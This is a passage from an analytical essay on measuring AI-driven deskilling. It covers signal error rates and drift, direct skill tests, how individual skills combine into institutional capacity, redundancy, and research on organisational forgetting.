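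*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues more generally that most measures of AI use don't separate empowering use from disempowering use. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost something important, or they may just be getting more done. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people being measured. Anthropic's classifier partly avoids this objection because it rates what happens in a conversation and is instructed not to count heavy use as dependency. The objection would apply fully to a deskilling signal that counted how often people ask for complete answers.

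### False alarms and drift

An unreliable signal may still seem useful for large groups, where errors about individuals could cancel out. A made-up example shows when this works.

Suppose that 10 percent of users have lost a skill, and that a signal flags 60 percent of them and 30 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it flags 60 of the 100 who have lost the skill and 270 of the 900 who haven't. That is 330 people, or 33 percent of users, and only 60 of them (18 percent) have lost the skill. An assistant that warned every flagged user about fading skills would be wrong more than four times out of five.

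The group estimate is easier to rescue. If both error rates are known, a standard correction from epidemiology recovers the true share:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here this gives (0.33 − 0.30) ÷ (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.10, which is correct even though most of the people the signal flags have not lost the skill.

This correction can only be applied once the error rates are known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers, and estimates the error rates from a calibration set, a sample for which the right grades are known. A calibration set for deskilling would need people whose ability was tested without AI, both before and after a period of using it, and almost nobody has that data.

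The error rates also have to stay the same. Suppose that people get used to asking for complete answers, and the false-alarm rate rises from 30 to 35 percent, but no one loses any more skill. The signal now fires for 37.5 percent of users (60 plus 315 out of 1,000), and the old correction gives (0.375 − 0.30) ÷ 0.30 = 0.25. The reported share of deskilled users rises from 10 to 25 percent only because people's habits changed.

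Drift can also hide a real loss. If the share of deskilled users doubled to 20 percent while the false-alarm rate fell to 26 percent, the corrected estimate would be about 9 percent. Adding more users reduces random error but fixes neither problem, because the drift affects the estimate as much with a hundred million users as with a thousand.

The estimate moves so much because the correction divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which is only 0.3 here, so any unnoticed change in the share of false alarms becomes more than three times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same effect when researchers measure an AI grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. In simulations where the gap was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the correction made the comparison worse than using the raw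 scores. In a test with real biology questions, the gap for a single grader was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one of the real comparisons, reusing the error rates led to the wrong model being rated better with high confidence.

Fiedler advises checking the error rates separately for each model before trusting a comparison. For a deskilling signal, that means checking them again for each new period and group of users, because the same office workers may differ between 2026 and 2028 at least as much as two models do.

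### Testing people directly

The most useful addition would be independent tests of consenting users, as Fan proposes. A caseworker who agreed would sometimes decide a short claim without AI, and her result would be compared with her earlier ones. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) measures how people do while talking to an AI about misinformation and then how they judge new examples without it. The conversations helped people with the claims they discussed, but the tests without AI showed no lasting skill at spotting false ones, which the conversations alone would not have revealed.

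The tests would have to start before the caseworker came to rely on the assistant, and they shouldn't come straight after a session with it. People in the fractions experiments did worse just after losing AI help, so she may need a few practice claims before each test.

Consent matters for practical as well as ethical reasons. An unannounced test looks to the user like the assistant has stopped working, so she may switch to another. But people who agree to tests may be more confident than those who refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone.

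Another approach is to plant errors and see whether people catch them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues put 11 altered facts into a chatbot's summary of an article and 20 false details into its travel advice, then counted how many remained in people's final work. In a third task, ranking survival equipment, the same people also worked without the chatbot, so the researchers could measure how much its bad advice affected each person's performance. An agency could run a similar test on closed claims, because planting errors in live ones could lead it to deny someone money.

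Catching an error is fairly good evidence that the caseworker can still judge a draft, but missing one is harder to interpret, since she may have been tired or in a hurry. If she kept missing equally difficult errors when given plenty of time, lost skill would be a more likely explanation. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also proposes sending human overseers examples they should flag, to find out whether they are just approving whatever the AI decides. One reply to the post points out that such tests concentrate on failures someone thought of in advance. They also ignore incentives. A caseworker might spot an error in the test but stay silent about a real one because she fears being held liable.

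Direct tests would have errors too, but probably fewer. If a test detected 90 percent of people who had lost the skill and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, two-thirds of the people it flagged would really have lost it. If its false-alarm rate then rose by five points, the estimate would rise from 10 percent to about 15 percent, instead of to 25 percent. Testing every user would be expensive and annoying, but a provider could test a few hundred volunteers every year to check whether the conversational signal's error rates had changed.

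## How do specialised skills combine into what an institution can do?

Even if those tests work and an unemployment agency knows exactly which of its caseworkers can still decide a claim without AI, it still doesn't know what the agency as a whole could do. Sixty capable caseworkers out of a hundred might be plenty or far too few, depending on what each of them does and who can stand in for whom.

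### Reasoning from people to groups

The best-known mistake in reasoning between individuals and groups is the ecological fallacy, inferring something about individuals from data about groups. Kozlowski and Klein (2000), in *A Multilevel Approach to Theory and Research in Organizations*, give the example of companies that spend more on training and also perform better. A manager can't use the size of that relationship to predict how much each employee's work would improve with more training. Such a prediction would often be too optimistic, because relationships between group averages tend to be stronger than those between individuals.

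The reverse mistake is to infer something about a group from data about its members. Kozlowski and Klein call this the atomistic fallacy and say that it is common in organisational psychology. Research may show that people with higher cognitive ability do their jobs better. An organisation that hires such people may do better too, but a study of individuals can't show that. For example, a caseworker who checks every fact twice might make fewer mistakes than her colleagues, but if everyone in the office did the same, the office might pay every claimant late.

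Anyone who concludes that an agency has become weaker because more users are deskilled risks making the same mistake, even if the evidence about the users is sound. They also need to explain how the users' skills combine, which differs from one kind of work to another.

### Composition and compilation

Composition is one of two ways Kozlowski and Klein describe in which a group gets its properties from its members. In composition, the group's property is essentially the same as the individual one. In a rowing crew, for example, everyone has to supply the same kind and amount of effort at the same moment, so the average rower's performance is a good guide to the crew's.

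In compilation, people contribute different things, and the result depends on how these fit together. A baseball team, for example, combines pitching, fielding and hitting from different players, and one team may win with a few power hitters while another wins with excellent pitching. The average pitching ability of all the players would therefore be a poor measure of how good the team is.

Most work falls somewhere between the two, and the same office may do both kinds. Ten caseworkers processing undisputed layoffs are fairly close to the rowing crew. After Michigan's agency had relied on a model to accuse thousands of people falsely of fraud, it needed something more like a baseball team. One person had to understand the model, another had to understand the law, and a third needed the authority to stop using the model. Adding good adjudicators can't make up for the absence of any of the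 three.

An average can mislead even when everyone has the same job. Two offices with ten caseworkers each could both average 60 out of 100 on a test without AI. In the first, everyone scores 60, while in the second, three people score 95 and seven score 45. If deciding a difficult claim takes a score of 80, nobody in the first office can do it, but three people in the second can. *The structure and function of human capital emergence* (Ployhart, Weekley and Baughman, 2006) dealt with this problem in a study of service employees' personalities by using both the average and the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A deskilling indicator would need to include at least an average and a measure of spread.

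### What happens between colleagues

Skills also change in value when people work together. *Emergence of the human capital resource* (Ployhart and Moliterno, 2011) is an influential account of how this happens. Human capital usually means the knowledge and skills of individuals, but Ployhart and Moliterno use the term for a resource that belongs to a whole unit, such as a team or an office, and emerges from what its members know and can do.

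In Ployhart and Moliterno's model, which Zabijakin Chatleska sets out in detail in *Multilevel Perspective of Human Capital Resources*, individuals bring both general abilities and skills specific to their workplace. How these combine depends on the complexity of the task, meaning how far people rely on each other to do it, and on the state of the group: whether its members communicate and coordinate, what they have learned and remember together, and how much they trust each other. Ployhart and Moliterno call these group states "the glue that binds unit members together". The result is the unit's human capital, which only partly resembles its members' individual skills. Eckardt, Tsai and colleagues (2021) write in *Human capital resource emergence and leadership* that it isn't a mere collection of individual human capital.

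If this is right, an office could lose capacity while every caseworker keeps her skills. Suppose people start taking their questions to the assistant instead of to the colleague with 17 years' experience. They may stop learning who knows what, and the colleague may stop hearing about the unusual cases that kept her in practice. The assistant's provider would see more questions but would have no record that colleagues were talking to each other less.

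So far, this account is more theory than finding. *The emergence of human capital* (2019) described the proposed processes as relatively untested, and Ray, Nyberg and Maltarich (2023), in *Human Capital Resources Emergence Theory*, still wrote that relatively little was known about how such resources emerge. Some support comes from Major League Baseball, where *Clarifying and empirically assessing the concept of human capital resource emergence* (2021) found a team-level link between human capital and performance, beyond what the individual players accounted for. If skills are worth more together than apart, losing them may also do more damage than the sum of the individual losses. But baseball keeps unusually good records of what each player does. In ordinary firms, according to Zabijakin Chatleska, researchers have mostly relied on managers' own reports or on proxies.

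### Average, best member, weakest link

For a single function, it's often enough to know which simple rule turns individual skills into a result. Kozlowski and Klein cover several such rules.

The simplest way to combine individual contributions is to add or average them, as with the sales of a district's sales staff. Undisputed claims work much like this. If every caseworker decides 10 percent fewer claims without AI, so does the office. But the consequences needn't be proportional. An office that receives 1,000 claims a week and can decide 1,050 has no backlog. After a 10 percent fall it can decide 945, and the backlog grows by 55 claims every week.

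Adding up individual skills may also be informative in service work. *Acquiring and Developing Human Capital in Service Contexts* (2011) studied 238 restaurants in one chain over ten quarters. In its model, changes in the staff's cognitive ability and personality lead to changes in their training and experience, which in turn lead to changes in each restaurant's service.

Some functions depend on a group's most capable member. Kozlowski and Klein give the example of a tank crew, which can assess its situation well if one person has high cognitive ability and the others take direction. A benefits office may likewise need only one person who remembers how an obscure rule works. But it matters whether the others take direction. Kozlowski and Klein also cite research on group decisions in which people spent nearly all their time discussing information they already shared, so what only one member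 knew had no effect. Similarly, if colleagues in the benefits office don't ask the expert, her skills add nothing to what the office can do.

Other functions depend on the weakest link. A climbing team goes at the pace of its slowest member, and one juror who holds out can cause a mistrial. Suppose that paying an insurance claim without AI takes five people in turn, who register it, gather the facts, decide it, calculate the amount and release the money. Each is the only one who knows their step, and each has a 0.9 chance of keeping the necessary skill. If they keep or lose it independently, the probability that the office can still pay claims is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59 percent. On average, 90 percent of the staff would still be skilled, but the office would have a 41 percent chance of being unable to pay any claims without AI.

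Training a second person for each step raises the chance that at least one person can do that step to 99 percent, and the chance that the whole process works to 95 percent.

### When redundancy hides the loss

Many functions need enough skilled people, rather than everyone or one exceptional person. A function has redundancy when more people or means can perform it than it needs. Suppose an agency has ten adjudicators who know how to decide disputed claims by hand, and any three of them could handle the urgent ones during an outage. The agency then has seven more adjudicators than it needs for the urgent claims.

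If each of n people independently keeps the skill with probability p, the chance that at least k of them still have it is

sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. Setting k to 1 gives the best-member case, and setting it to n gives the weakest link. The table compares the five one-person steps with the ten adjudicators. The last column shows what happens if the ten always keep or lose the skill together.

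| Chance that each person keeps the skill | All five one-person steps still work | At least 3 of 10 keep it, independently | At least 3 of 10 keep it, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 99.8% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 94.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 62% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 32% | 20% |

If the ten adjudicators lose the skill independently, the agency's chance of coping falls slowly at first and then quickly. It falls by only about five percentage points as each adjudicator's chance of keeping the skill drops from 0.9 to 0.5, but by more than 60 points as that chance drops from 0.5 to 0.2. A manager who ran an outage drill every year would probably see several successes in a row and then a run of failures, even though the staff had been losing skill throughout.

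Redundancy keeps the agency's results steady during the early loss, so signals from the ten individuals could provide a warning years before the drill does. But to interpret them, someone has to know how many people the function needs. Without that number, a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 looks worse than one from 0.5 to 0.3, although the smaller fall does far more damage.

The evidence also has to be fairly precise. If an observer knows only that each adjudicator's chance of being skilled is between 0.3 and 0.5, the agency's chance of coping could be anywhere from 62 to 94.5 percent. If the apparent rise in deskilled users from 10 to 25 percent in the earlier drift example were real, the ten adjudicators would still have enough skilled people over 99.9 percent of the time. For the five one-person steps, however, the chance of paying claims would fall from 59 to 24 percent.

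These figures simplify by treating skill as something people either have or lack, and they leave out what a newcomer could learn from the agency's records and routines. Still, they show that we can infer little about what the agency can do from the share of skilled staff alone.

### Losing a skill together

The independent figures hold only if one adjudicator's loss of the skill doesn't make another's more or less likely. Redundancy works in that case because eight out of ten people are unlikely to lose the same skill separately. In a common-cause loss, many people lose the same ability at once for the same reason, so they can't replace one another. If the ten adjudicators all keep the skill or all lose it, with even odds, the agency can cope 50 percent of the time instead of 94.5 percent, and having ten adjudicators protects it no better than having one.

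The five-step process is more likely to survive if all five people keep or lose their skills together. It then works 90 percent of the time instead of 59 percent, because the failures coincide instead of being spread over many occasions. When it does fail, however, the agency has to replace all five people rather than one. Whether common-cause loss makes failure more likely therefore depends on how the work is organised, but it generally makes recovery harder.

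A small risk that everyone loses a skill from a common cause can account for almost all of an institution's risk of failure. In the earlier example, ten adjudicators each have a 0.9 chance of keeping the skill, and the agency fails if fewer than three keep it. If their losses are independent, the chance of failure is about 1 in 2.7 million. If there is instead a 5 percent chance that all ten lose the skill together, and each otherwise keeps it with a probability of about 0.947, each person's overall chance is still 0.9, but the agency's chance of failure rises to 1 in 20. Across many such agencies, about 10 percent of adjudicators would have lost the skill in either case, so a count of deskilled users can't distinguish the two unless it also records who works with whom.

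### Does a shared assistant cause common losses?

There are good reasons to expect colleagues to lose the same skills at about the same time. An agency usually introduces an AI assistant to a whole team at once, so everyone is likely to stop practising the tasks the assistant does well at about the same time. Managers may then raise everyone's targets to a level that only someone using AI can reach. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after a decade with an automated system are a small example of this shared loss.

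However, people use the same assistant differently. In the Trio trial, some programmers left all the coding to the AI while others questioned it until they understood its code, and their quiz scores differed widely. Colleagues also start with different levels of skill. An adjudicator who decided claims by hand for 17 years has more skill to lose than a newcomer, but she may take longer to fall below the level the agency needs. These differences spread the losses out over time, which gives an agency a chance to notice the first ones.

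Never-skilling probably affects staff more uniformly than deskilling does, because everyone who joins after the assistant arrives learns the job with it and has no older habits to fall back on. An agency could then employ ten adjudicators, of whom only those hired before the assistant arrived can do the job without it.

Buying assistants from two companies would protect against an outage at one of them, but it wouldn't do much to preserve skills. People lose skills because they no longer do the work, whichever company's product does it for them.

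So a shared assistant probably makes losses more alike without making them identical, and the true figures should fall somewhere between the last two columns of the table. Researchers could find out where by testing whole offices. If half of all adjudicators had lost the skill independently, about 89 percent of ten-person offices would have between three and seven people who still had it. If the losses were completely shared, either all ten people in an office would still have it or none would.

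### Is widespread erosion already a collective failure?

In the argument so far, individual losses may or may not add up to an institutional loss. Another view is that when many people in an organisation lose skills at the same time, the organisation has already failed.

BCG, a consultancy, uses the term "distributed de-skilling" for the simultaneous erosion of skills across hundreds or thousands of employees. It claims that this is a larger danger than one employee's loss of skill, and that the cause is how organisations design work around AI rather than a lack of talent. Of the 70 senior executives BCG asked, half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60 percent expected it to be a material threat within three to five years. A third mentioned a decline in mentoring, coaching and knowledge sharing, and some described employees who consulted a language model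 instead of a colleague.

The survey shows little more than that executives are worried. BCG didn't test anyone's skills, and it sells advice on how to organise companies. An executive who sees staff accepting AI output without question may be seeing deskilling, haste or sensible delegation.

Tested against the table, the claim is roughly right for work that adds up, such as processing undisputed claims, because each person's loss reduces the office's total. It's too strong for the ten adjudicators. If six of them can still decide disputed claims, the agency can do everything it could before, but it has lost its margin for resignations, illness and further deskilling. That loss matters, but the phrase "distributed de-skilling" doesn't distinguish it from being unable to function.

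BCG is more persuasive when it argues that people who use the same AI tools come to think alike. In its survey, 49 percent of executives also reported less diversity of thinking. This would matter most for work that consists of checking. Suppose a caseworker, a quality auditor and an appeal judge each notice half of all serious errors in a draft decision. If they notice errors independently, only one in eight gets past all three. If they have learned to find the same things plausible, and so miss the same errors, half get past, even though each of them is as good at spotting errors as before.

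The philosopher Avigail Ferdman argues in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025) that deskilling is collective. People become skilled through long practice and by learning from their mistakes, usually with a mentor who teaches them both how to do something and why it's worth doing well. Their surroundings also encourage some activities and discourage others. As AI takes over more activities, people get fewer occasions to practise, and Ferdman calls a setting that restricts practice in this way "capacity-hostile". Ferdman considers it unrealistic to expect individuals to resist by willpower alone. As fewer people value mastery, newcomers have fewer mentors and less reason to want one, so the skill fades further.

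By "capacity", Ferdman means basic human powers such as thinking, creating, caring for others and making an effort, rather than institutional capacity. The paper is about whether people flourish, and Ferdman allows that losing a particular skill, such as coding or basket-weaving, may be harmless. An agency could therefore work well in a setting that Ferdman would call hostile, or break down because one flourishing specialist had retired.

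The argument does give a reason to expect losses to be shared and hard to reverse. If the way a workplace arranges its tasks causes the loss, everyone there is exposed to it, and the few who keep their skills have nobody to pass them on to. The cause would also be largely outside any one worker's control, which suggests that the institution should act. An adjudicator who insists on deciding claims by hand will miss her targets, but her agency can make doing so part of her job.

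Suppose the agency has four of its ten adjudicators decide some claims without AI every week, so that each keeps the skill with a probability of 0.9, while the assistant causes the other six to lose it completely. There is a 95 percent chance that at least three of the four will still have the skill. The chance would be about the same if all ten adjudicators had independent 50 percent chances of keeping it. If five people practise instead of four, the chance that at least three keep the skill rises to 99 percent. An Indian bank that BCG describes instead holds an AI-free session for all its functions on the first Friday of each month. This gives everyone a little practice, but it may not be enough for difficult work.

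Agencies may have trouble justifying either arrangement. Social Europe's *AI's real danger is what it does well* argues that institutions erode faster than individuals, because a person who leans too heavily on a tool can feel it and stop, while an institution saves money at once and the harm from lost capacity comes later. The claim about individuals is doubtful, since people are poor judges of slow changes in their own ability. The point about money is stronger. If three adjudicators are enough in an outage, keeping ten practised looks like paying to maintain seven people's unused skills.

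### Whose skills would be informative?

A deskilling signal is most informative about an institution when it comes from someone nobody can replace. If only one person knows how to release payments by hand, the institution loses that ability when she does. The same is true of the few people who could redesign a faulty procedure. In larger groups, the signal matters mainly when the number of people who still have the skill is close to the number needed. For a routine task that hundreds of people can do, the signal is some evidence about speed and backlogs, but weak evidence about whether the institution could keep operating.

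People who check and teach others deserve attention out of proportion to their numbers. If an auditor can no longer spot bad decisions, any caseworker's mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. When the last adjudicator who can train newcomers loses her skill, any shortage elsewhere becomes much harder to fix.

A conversational signal is least reliable for small groups like these. With the 30 percent false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the signal has a 66 percent chance of flagging at least one of three specialists who all still have their skills. Three people are also too few for the correction that works on large groups.

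For these roles, the agency hardly needs the signal. It can list the functions it must keep running, find out who can perform each one, and give those people an old case to work through without AI, which takes an afternoon for three people.

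## Can an institution remember what its members forget?

An adjudicator may forget how to handle a claim from someone who quit over unsafe staffing, but she can look up the rule, copy the questions from a similar case, or ask a colleague who remembers. The agency can then still decide the claim correctly, even though she couldn't have done so alone. If she were tested on an old case without AI and also without the manual or her colleagues, the result would understate what the agency can do.

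An agency can also lose knowledge when none of its staff have forgotten anything, because the one person who understood a rule has retired. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to measure how fast organisations lose knowledge, and a few have tried to find out how much of the loss comes from people forgetting and how much from people leaving.

### Where organisations keep knowledge

An organisation's memory includes what its members know and what it keeps in its records, routines, roles, tools and working relationships. Walsh and Ungson (1991), in an influential account, define organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's history that may affect how it interprets events and makes decisions. They write that this information can be stored in five places inside an organisation: its people, culture, procedures, structure of roles and workplace layout. They also include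 outside archives, such as former employees and government files.

A claim form is a simple example of memory in a procedure. Whoever designed the form knew that a person's reason for leaving a job affects the claim and included a question about it. A new caseworker who knows no employment law will still collect that fact.

Working relationships hold another kind of memory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner named transactive memory in the 1980s. It is a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. Ten caseworkers needn't all remember the rules for seasonal farm workers if they all know which colleague does. *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, by López and Suñé, cites work by Olivera on how such networks store and retrieve an organisation's knowledge, and points out that staff turnover can disrupt them. When the expert on farm workers leaves, the agency loses her knowledge, and her colleagues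 no longer know whom to ask. Knowledge of who knows what can also fade without anyone leaving, if people ask an AI assistant instead of each other.

Parts of an institution's memory other than its people can also fail. In *Organizational Forgetting*, Argote (2013) mentions lost records, obsolete technologies and decaying social networks. An assistant's conversations would reveal little about these.

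### How fast organisations forget

Most measurements start from the learning curve, the tendency of unit costs to fall as an organisation makes more of something. The classic version counts everything the organisation has produced and assumes that none of the experience fades. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) tested that assumption on the US shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They let older production count for less than recent production and found that knowledge gained in production faded quickly. Hiring and firing made no significant difference. They thought the shipyards' structure might have protected them from the effects of turnover.

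This founding case now looks weak. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from original documents in the US National Archives and accounted for changes in the mix of ships. The estimated rates of forgetting were much lower than earlier estimates, and Thompson concluded that they "may well be zero".

Later estimates of how quickly organizations forget vary widely. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but stores kept only about 47 percent of their knowledge from one month to the next. Benkard (2000) used labour records for each aircraft built by a manufacturer whose production rate rose and fell sharply, and estimated that the firm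 kept about 61 percent of its experience over a year. *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education* (Sune and Fernandez, 2009) reports both figures. Forgetting can also affect quality. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (Agrawal and Muthulingam, 2015) found forgetting in data on 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer.

The pizza figure can't literally be the share of its knowledge that a store keeps each month, because keeping 47.4 percent a month would leave about 0.01 percent after a year, and no pizza store forgets practically everything it knows each year. Researchers in these studies calculate the "stock of knowledge" from past output. They look for the discount on old output that best explains today's costs, and they call that discount the forgetting rate. It may be steep because staff have forgotten things, because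 they have left, or because the store has a new oven and the old tricks no longer help.

A high rate also doesn't mean that performance is getting worse, since a store that keeps making pizzas keeps gaining experience, and its costs may stay level or fall. The rate shows how much today's performance depends on recent practice, but not which tasks an organisation can no longer do or how long it would take to relearn them.

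Some organisations come through an interruption with little damage. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on two aircraft, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011, before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around the time of the strikes and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had replaced the strikers on the production line, which kept the skills in use while the workers were out. But a strike is short compared with years of working with AI, and these supervisors knew how to build aeroplanes. In an agency where AI drafts every decision, the supervisors may be as out of practice as the caseworkers.

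### Forgetting or leaving

When researchers have figures only for a whole organisation, they can't tell whether its people forgot or left. David and Brachet (2011) separated the two in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, using records of ambulance crews in Mississippi.

David and Brachet chose a good setting for this, because dispatchers send whichever ambulance is close and available, so experienced paramedics don't get easier patients, and the records identify the paramedic on each run. They used about 613,000 emergency runs for injuries between 1991 and 2005 to reconstruct each paramedic's experience, and analysed performance from 2001 onwards. They measured the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes, and adjusted for the type of injury, the patient, the procedures, the time of day and many other factors.

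As a check, they repeated the analysis on the time between the emergency call and the crew's alert, which paramedics can't influence. As expected, experience made no difference.

Their model gives each paramedic a stock of experience that fades and grows:

experience now = λ × experience three months ago + injury runs since then

David and Brachet estimated the share that survives three months, λ (lambda), at 0.771. For people who have left the company, the model uses a separate share, γ (gamma), which they estimated at 0.369.

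If a paramedic with experience worth 100 runs stays at her company, about 77 of those runs still count towards its performance three months later. If she leaves, only about 37 do. Of the 63 lost, 23 would have faded anyway (a decay effect of 0.229) and 40 are lost because she left (a turnover effect of 0.402). After allowing for what the newcomer contributes, David and Brachet attribute 62 percent of organisational forgetting to turnover and 38 percent to skill decay.

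By that accounting, a signal based only on decay in current users would miss most of the forgetting in these companies. A paramedic who leaves drops out of the data, and her replacement has no earlier skill level against which to measure a decline.

However, the 62 percent applies to a single job in which a complete novice replaces a paramedic of average experience, not to a whole company's losses in a typical quarter. Suppose a company has ten equally experienced paramedics and one leaves. The company then loses about 23 percent of its experience to decay and another 4 percent to the departure. This is consistent with the estimate for whole companies, which is that about 70 percent of experience survives each quarter, compared with 77 percent if nobody had left. A perfect decay signal would therefore detect most of the loss across a company with few departures, even though it would miss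 most of the loss in the job that changed hands.

The study also helps explain why earlier researchers had trouble finding any effect of turnover. They usually had only hiring and departure rates, and two companies can report the same rate when one loses a veteran and the other a beginner. When David and Brachet compared each area with itself over time, these rates explained almost nothing. An agency that wants to correct a deskilling signal for turnover therefore has to know how many people left, who they were, and what they could do.

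For each extra day since a paramedic's last injury run, the next one took about a second longer. Experience with medical emergencies, such as strokes and heart attacks, did little or nothing to improve performance on injury runs. If the benefits of practice are that specific, a caseworker who spends her days instructing an assistant on claims may not be keeping up her ability to decide them herself.

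The differences in performance were modest. A 50 percent increase in experience shortened a run by about 40 seconds. By the same estimates, a paramedic who lost three-quarters of her experience would take about 5 percent longer, or two minutes on an average run. Although that delay could matter to an injured patient, the ambulance would still reach them.

The model is also a poor guide to knowledge that people seldom use. It discounts old runs so heavily that a paramedic who makes 18 injury runs every three months has experience worth about 75 runs after three years and 79 after seventeen. That discounting may be reasonable for speed on a common task, but it would be strange for an adjudicator, who may need to remember a rule that last came up ten years ago.

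David and Brachet warn against applying their results where people produce something jointly. An ambulance company also has unusually little opportunity to match people to tasks, since it can't hold a badly injured patient for its best crew. An agency can pass a difficult claim to a specialist, and its files may preserve more of what a departing adjudicator knew. The model's γ might be higher at an agency, but nobody seems to have measured it.

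Productivity can fall even if nobody forgets anything. López and Suñé spent a year following a production line that cut salted cod, shift by shift. The company had about three regular cutters and brought in temporary workers when demand rose. The line became less productive when the temporary workers arrived, because they worked cautiously near the saw and lowered the average experience. López and Suñé call this a form of organisational forgetting. Something similar could happen in a benefits office that hired hundreds of people during a surge in claims, but no individual's conversations would show a decline.

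### What structure can protect

Rao and Argote (2006) ran an experiment to test whether structure protects groups from turnover. They varied how much each group's membership changed and whether the group had clearly specified roles and routines. As Sune and Fernandez summarise the results, structured groups did better than unstructured ones when members were replaced, but structure made no difference when membership stayed the same. An agency could therefore neglect its procedures for years without visible harm, and discover their value only when people began to leave. Turnover still did some harm even with structure, because groups that kept their members improved more.

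Structure may also slow learning. Carley (1992), in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, simulated organisations that faced a stream of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for one person. Hierarchies suffered less from turnover than teams did, because managers at the top limited the damage that one inexperienced analyst could do. But teams learned faster and better when the newcomers were novices or fitted in well. These results come from a computer model, and real agencies usually combine features of hierarchies and teams.

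Sune and Fernandez looked for the same protection in a Spanish university department, where they interviewed people about 33 changes of lecturer or coordinator on 25 courses. New lecturers typically spent four times as long as usual on preparation in their first semester and needed at least three semesters to become expert. Changes were less disruptive where the coordinator had written down the content, exercises and rules, and more disruptive where each lecturer had a separate specialism. Replacing a coordinator was more disruptive than replacing a lecturer, so the department still relied on one person per course for much of its memory. The figures are participants' own estimates from a single department, but they give an idea of how much time good documentation can save.

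The study closest to the case of a benefits agency is Hong's *When does employee turnover matter?* (2025), which covers information technology projects at 94 US federal agencies. Hong theorises that centralised agencies with standardised tasks keep more of their knowledge when people leave, so turnover disrupts them less. According to 20forty's *Organizational Memory Loss* (2026), a newsletter, the study found significant disruption where individuals held most of the knowledge, and continuity where it was part of processes and repeatable workflows.

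Hong studied people who leave, but the result probably also applies to deskilled people who stay, at least for standard tasks, because a procedure that helps a newcomer should also help a veteran whose skills are rusty. It is less clear whether it applies to unusual tasks. *Organizational Memory and Snap Back Performance in Public Agencies* reports that research on turnover in public agencies has concentrated on routine, frequent work, and examines rare and extraordinary tasks instead. An agency that lost its AI would have to handle both kinds of task. A rusty adjudicator can use a checklist to find out what to ask after an ordinary resignation, but it won't cover a case that its writer didn't foresee.

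### When nobody can use the records

Written knowledge is only useful if someone can find it and understand it. A 470-page policy manual helps an adjudicator who already suspects which rule applies, but is much less useful to one who doesn't know the rule exists. Records may also leave out things that nobody knew were important, as US engineers discovered when they tried to remake Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. And sometimes people don't look at the records. In one consultant's anecdote, published by 20forty, an organisation documented the same failures after two large projects and repeated them in a third.

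Rohde argues that AI can make this problem worse while hiding it. Rohde uses "capability masking" for managers' mistaken belief that plausible output has replaced the ability behind it, and "capability erosion" for the loss of skill that follows. Rohde compares the result to a debt, since the organisation keeps up its output by using up skills it will need later. The loss includes knowledge of how a system developed and why it works as it does.

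Software projects are a good place to examine this because they usually keep a record of every change to the code. Rohde cites a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers worked on large projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. Among other problems, they reported that the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the project. Their reports support the claim that even a thorough record can leave out things people need to know. The trial doesn't show that anyone's ability eroded, and AI tools have improved a great deal since then.

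Yao's argument about capacity dissolution would hold even if those tools became perfect, because Yao assumes an AI that carries out every task flawlessly once people have set the goals. An agency with such an AI could send an applicant a clear and correct decision even if no one the applicant could reach was able to explain why the rule was written that way. Yao expects the loss to compound, because each successful delegation gives people one less chance to practise questioning the work. Keeping a few experts wouldn't be enough if applicants and caseworkers had no practical way to get reasons from them.

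Both papers are arguments rather than measurements, and neither estimates how many organisations are losing their memory this way or how fast. But they identify a loss that the studies of forgetting could miss, because those studies judge an organisation's knowledge by its output. If AI keeps costs low and decisions quick, an organisation that is losing its memory would still look very healthy on a learning curve.

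The research on structure also assumes that people can still carry out the routines when others leave. That may stop being true if the routines move into AI systems. Suppose an agency turns its checklists into instructions for an assistant that gathers the facts, picks the questions and sends unusual claims to a specialist. The work becomes more standardised, and turnover may well do less harm than before, since a newcomer's drafts now contain the same questions as a veteran's. But the agency loses the routine whenever the assistant is unavailable, so it copes worse with an outage than it used to. A measure of how standardised its work is would therefore suggest that its fallback capacity had improved when it had declined.

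AI could also improve an organisation's memory. Ohio's adjudicators already use it to navigate their policy manual, and an assistant could draft a short explanation of every unusual decision for colleagues to read years later. Yao recommends that institutions record where human judgement corrected the system, and give newcomers hard cases. These records would add to fallback capacity only if staff could find and understand them without AI.

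An agency could measure the difference by randomly dividing its adjudicators into three groups and having them all decide a batch of closed claims without AI. The first group would work alone, the second would have the manual, forms and old files, and the third would have these and could also consult colleagues. If the second group did much better than the first, the records would be making up for some of what people had forgotten. If the third did better still, some of the agency's memory would be in its working relationships. Repeating the exercise with recent recruits would show whether those resources still help people who have never done the job without AI.

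## Have individual and institutional skill losses gone together in the past?
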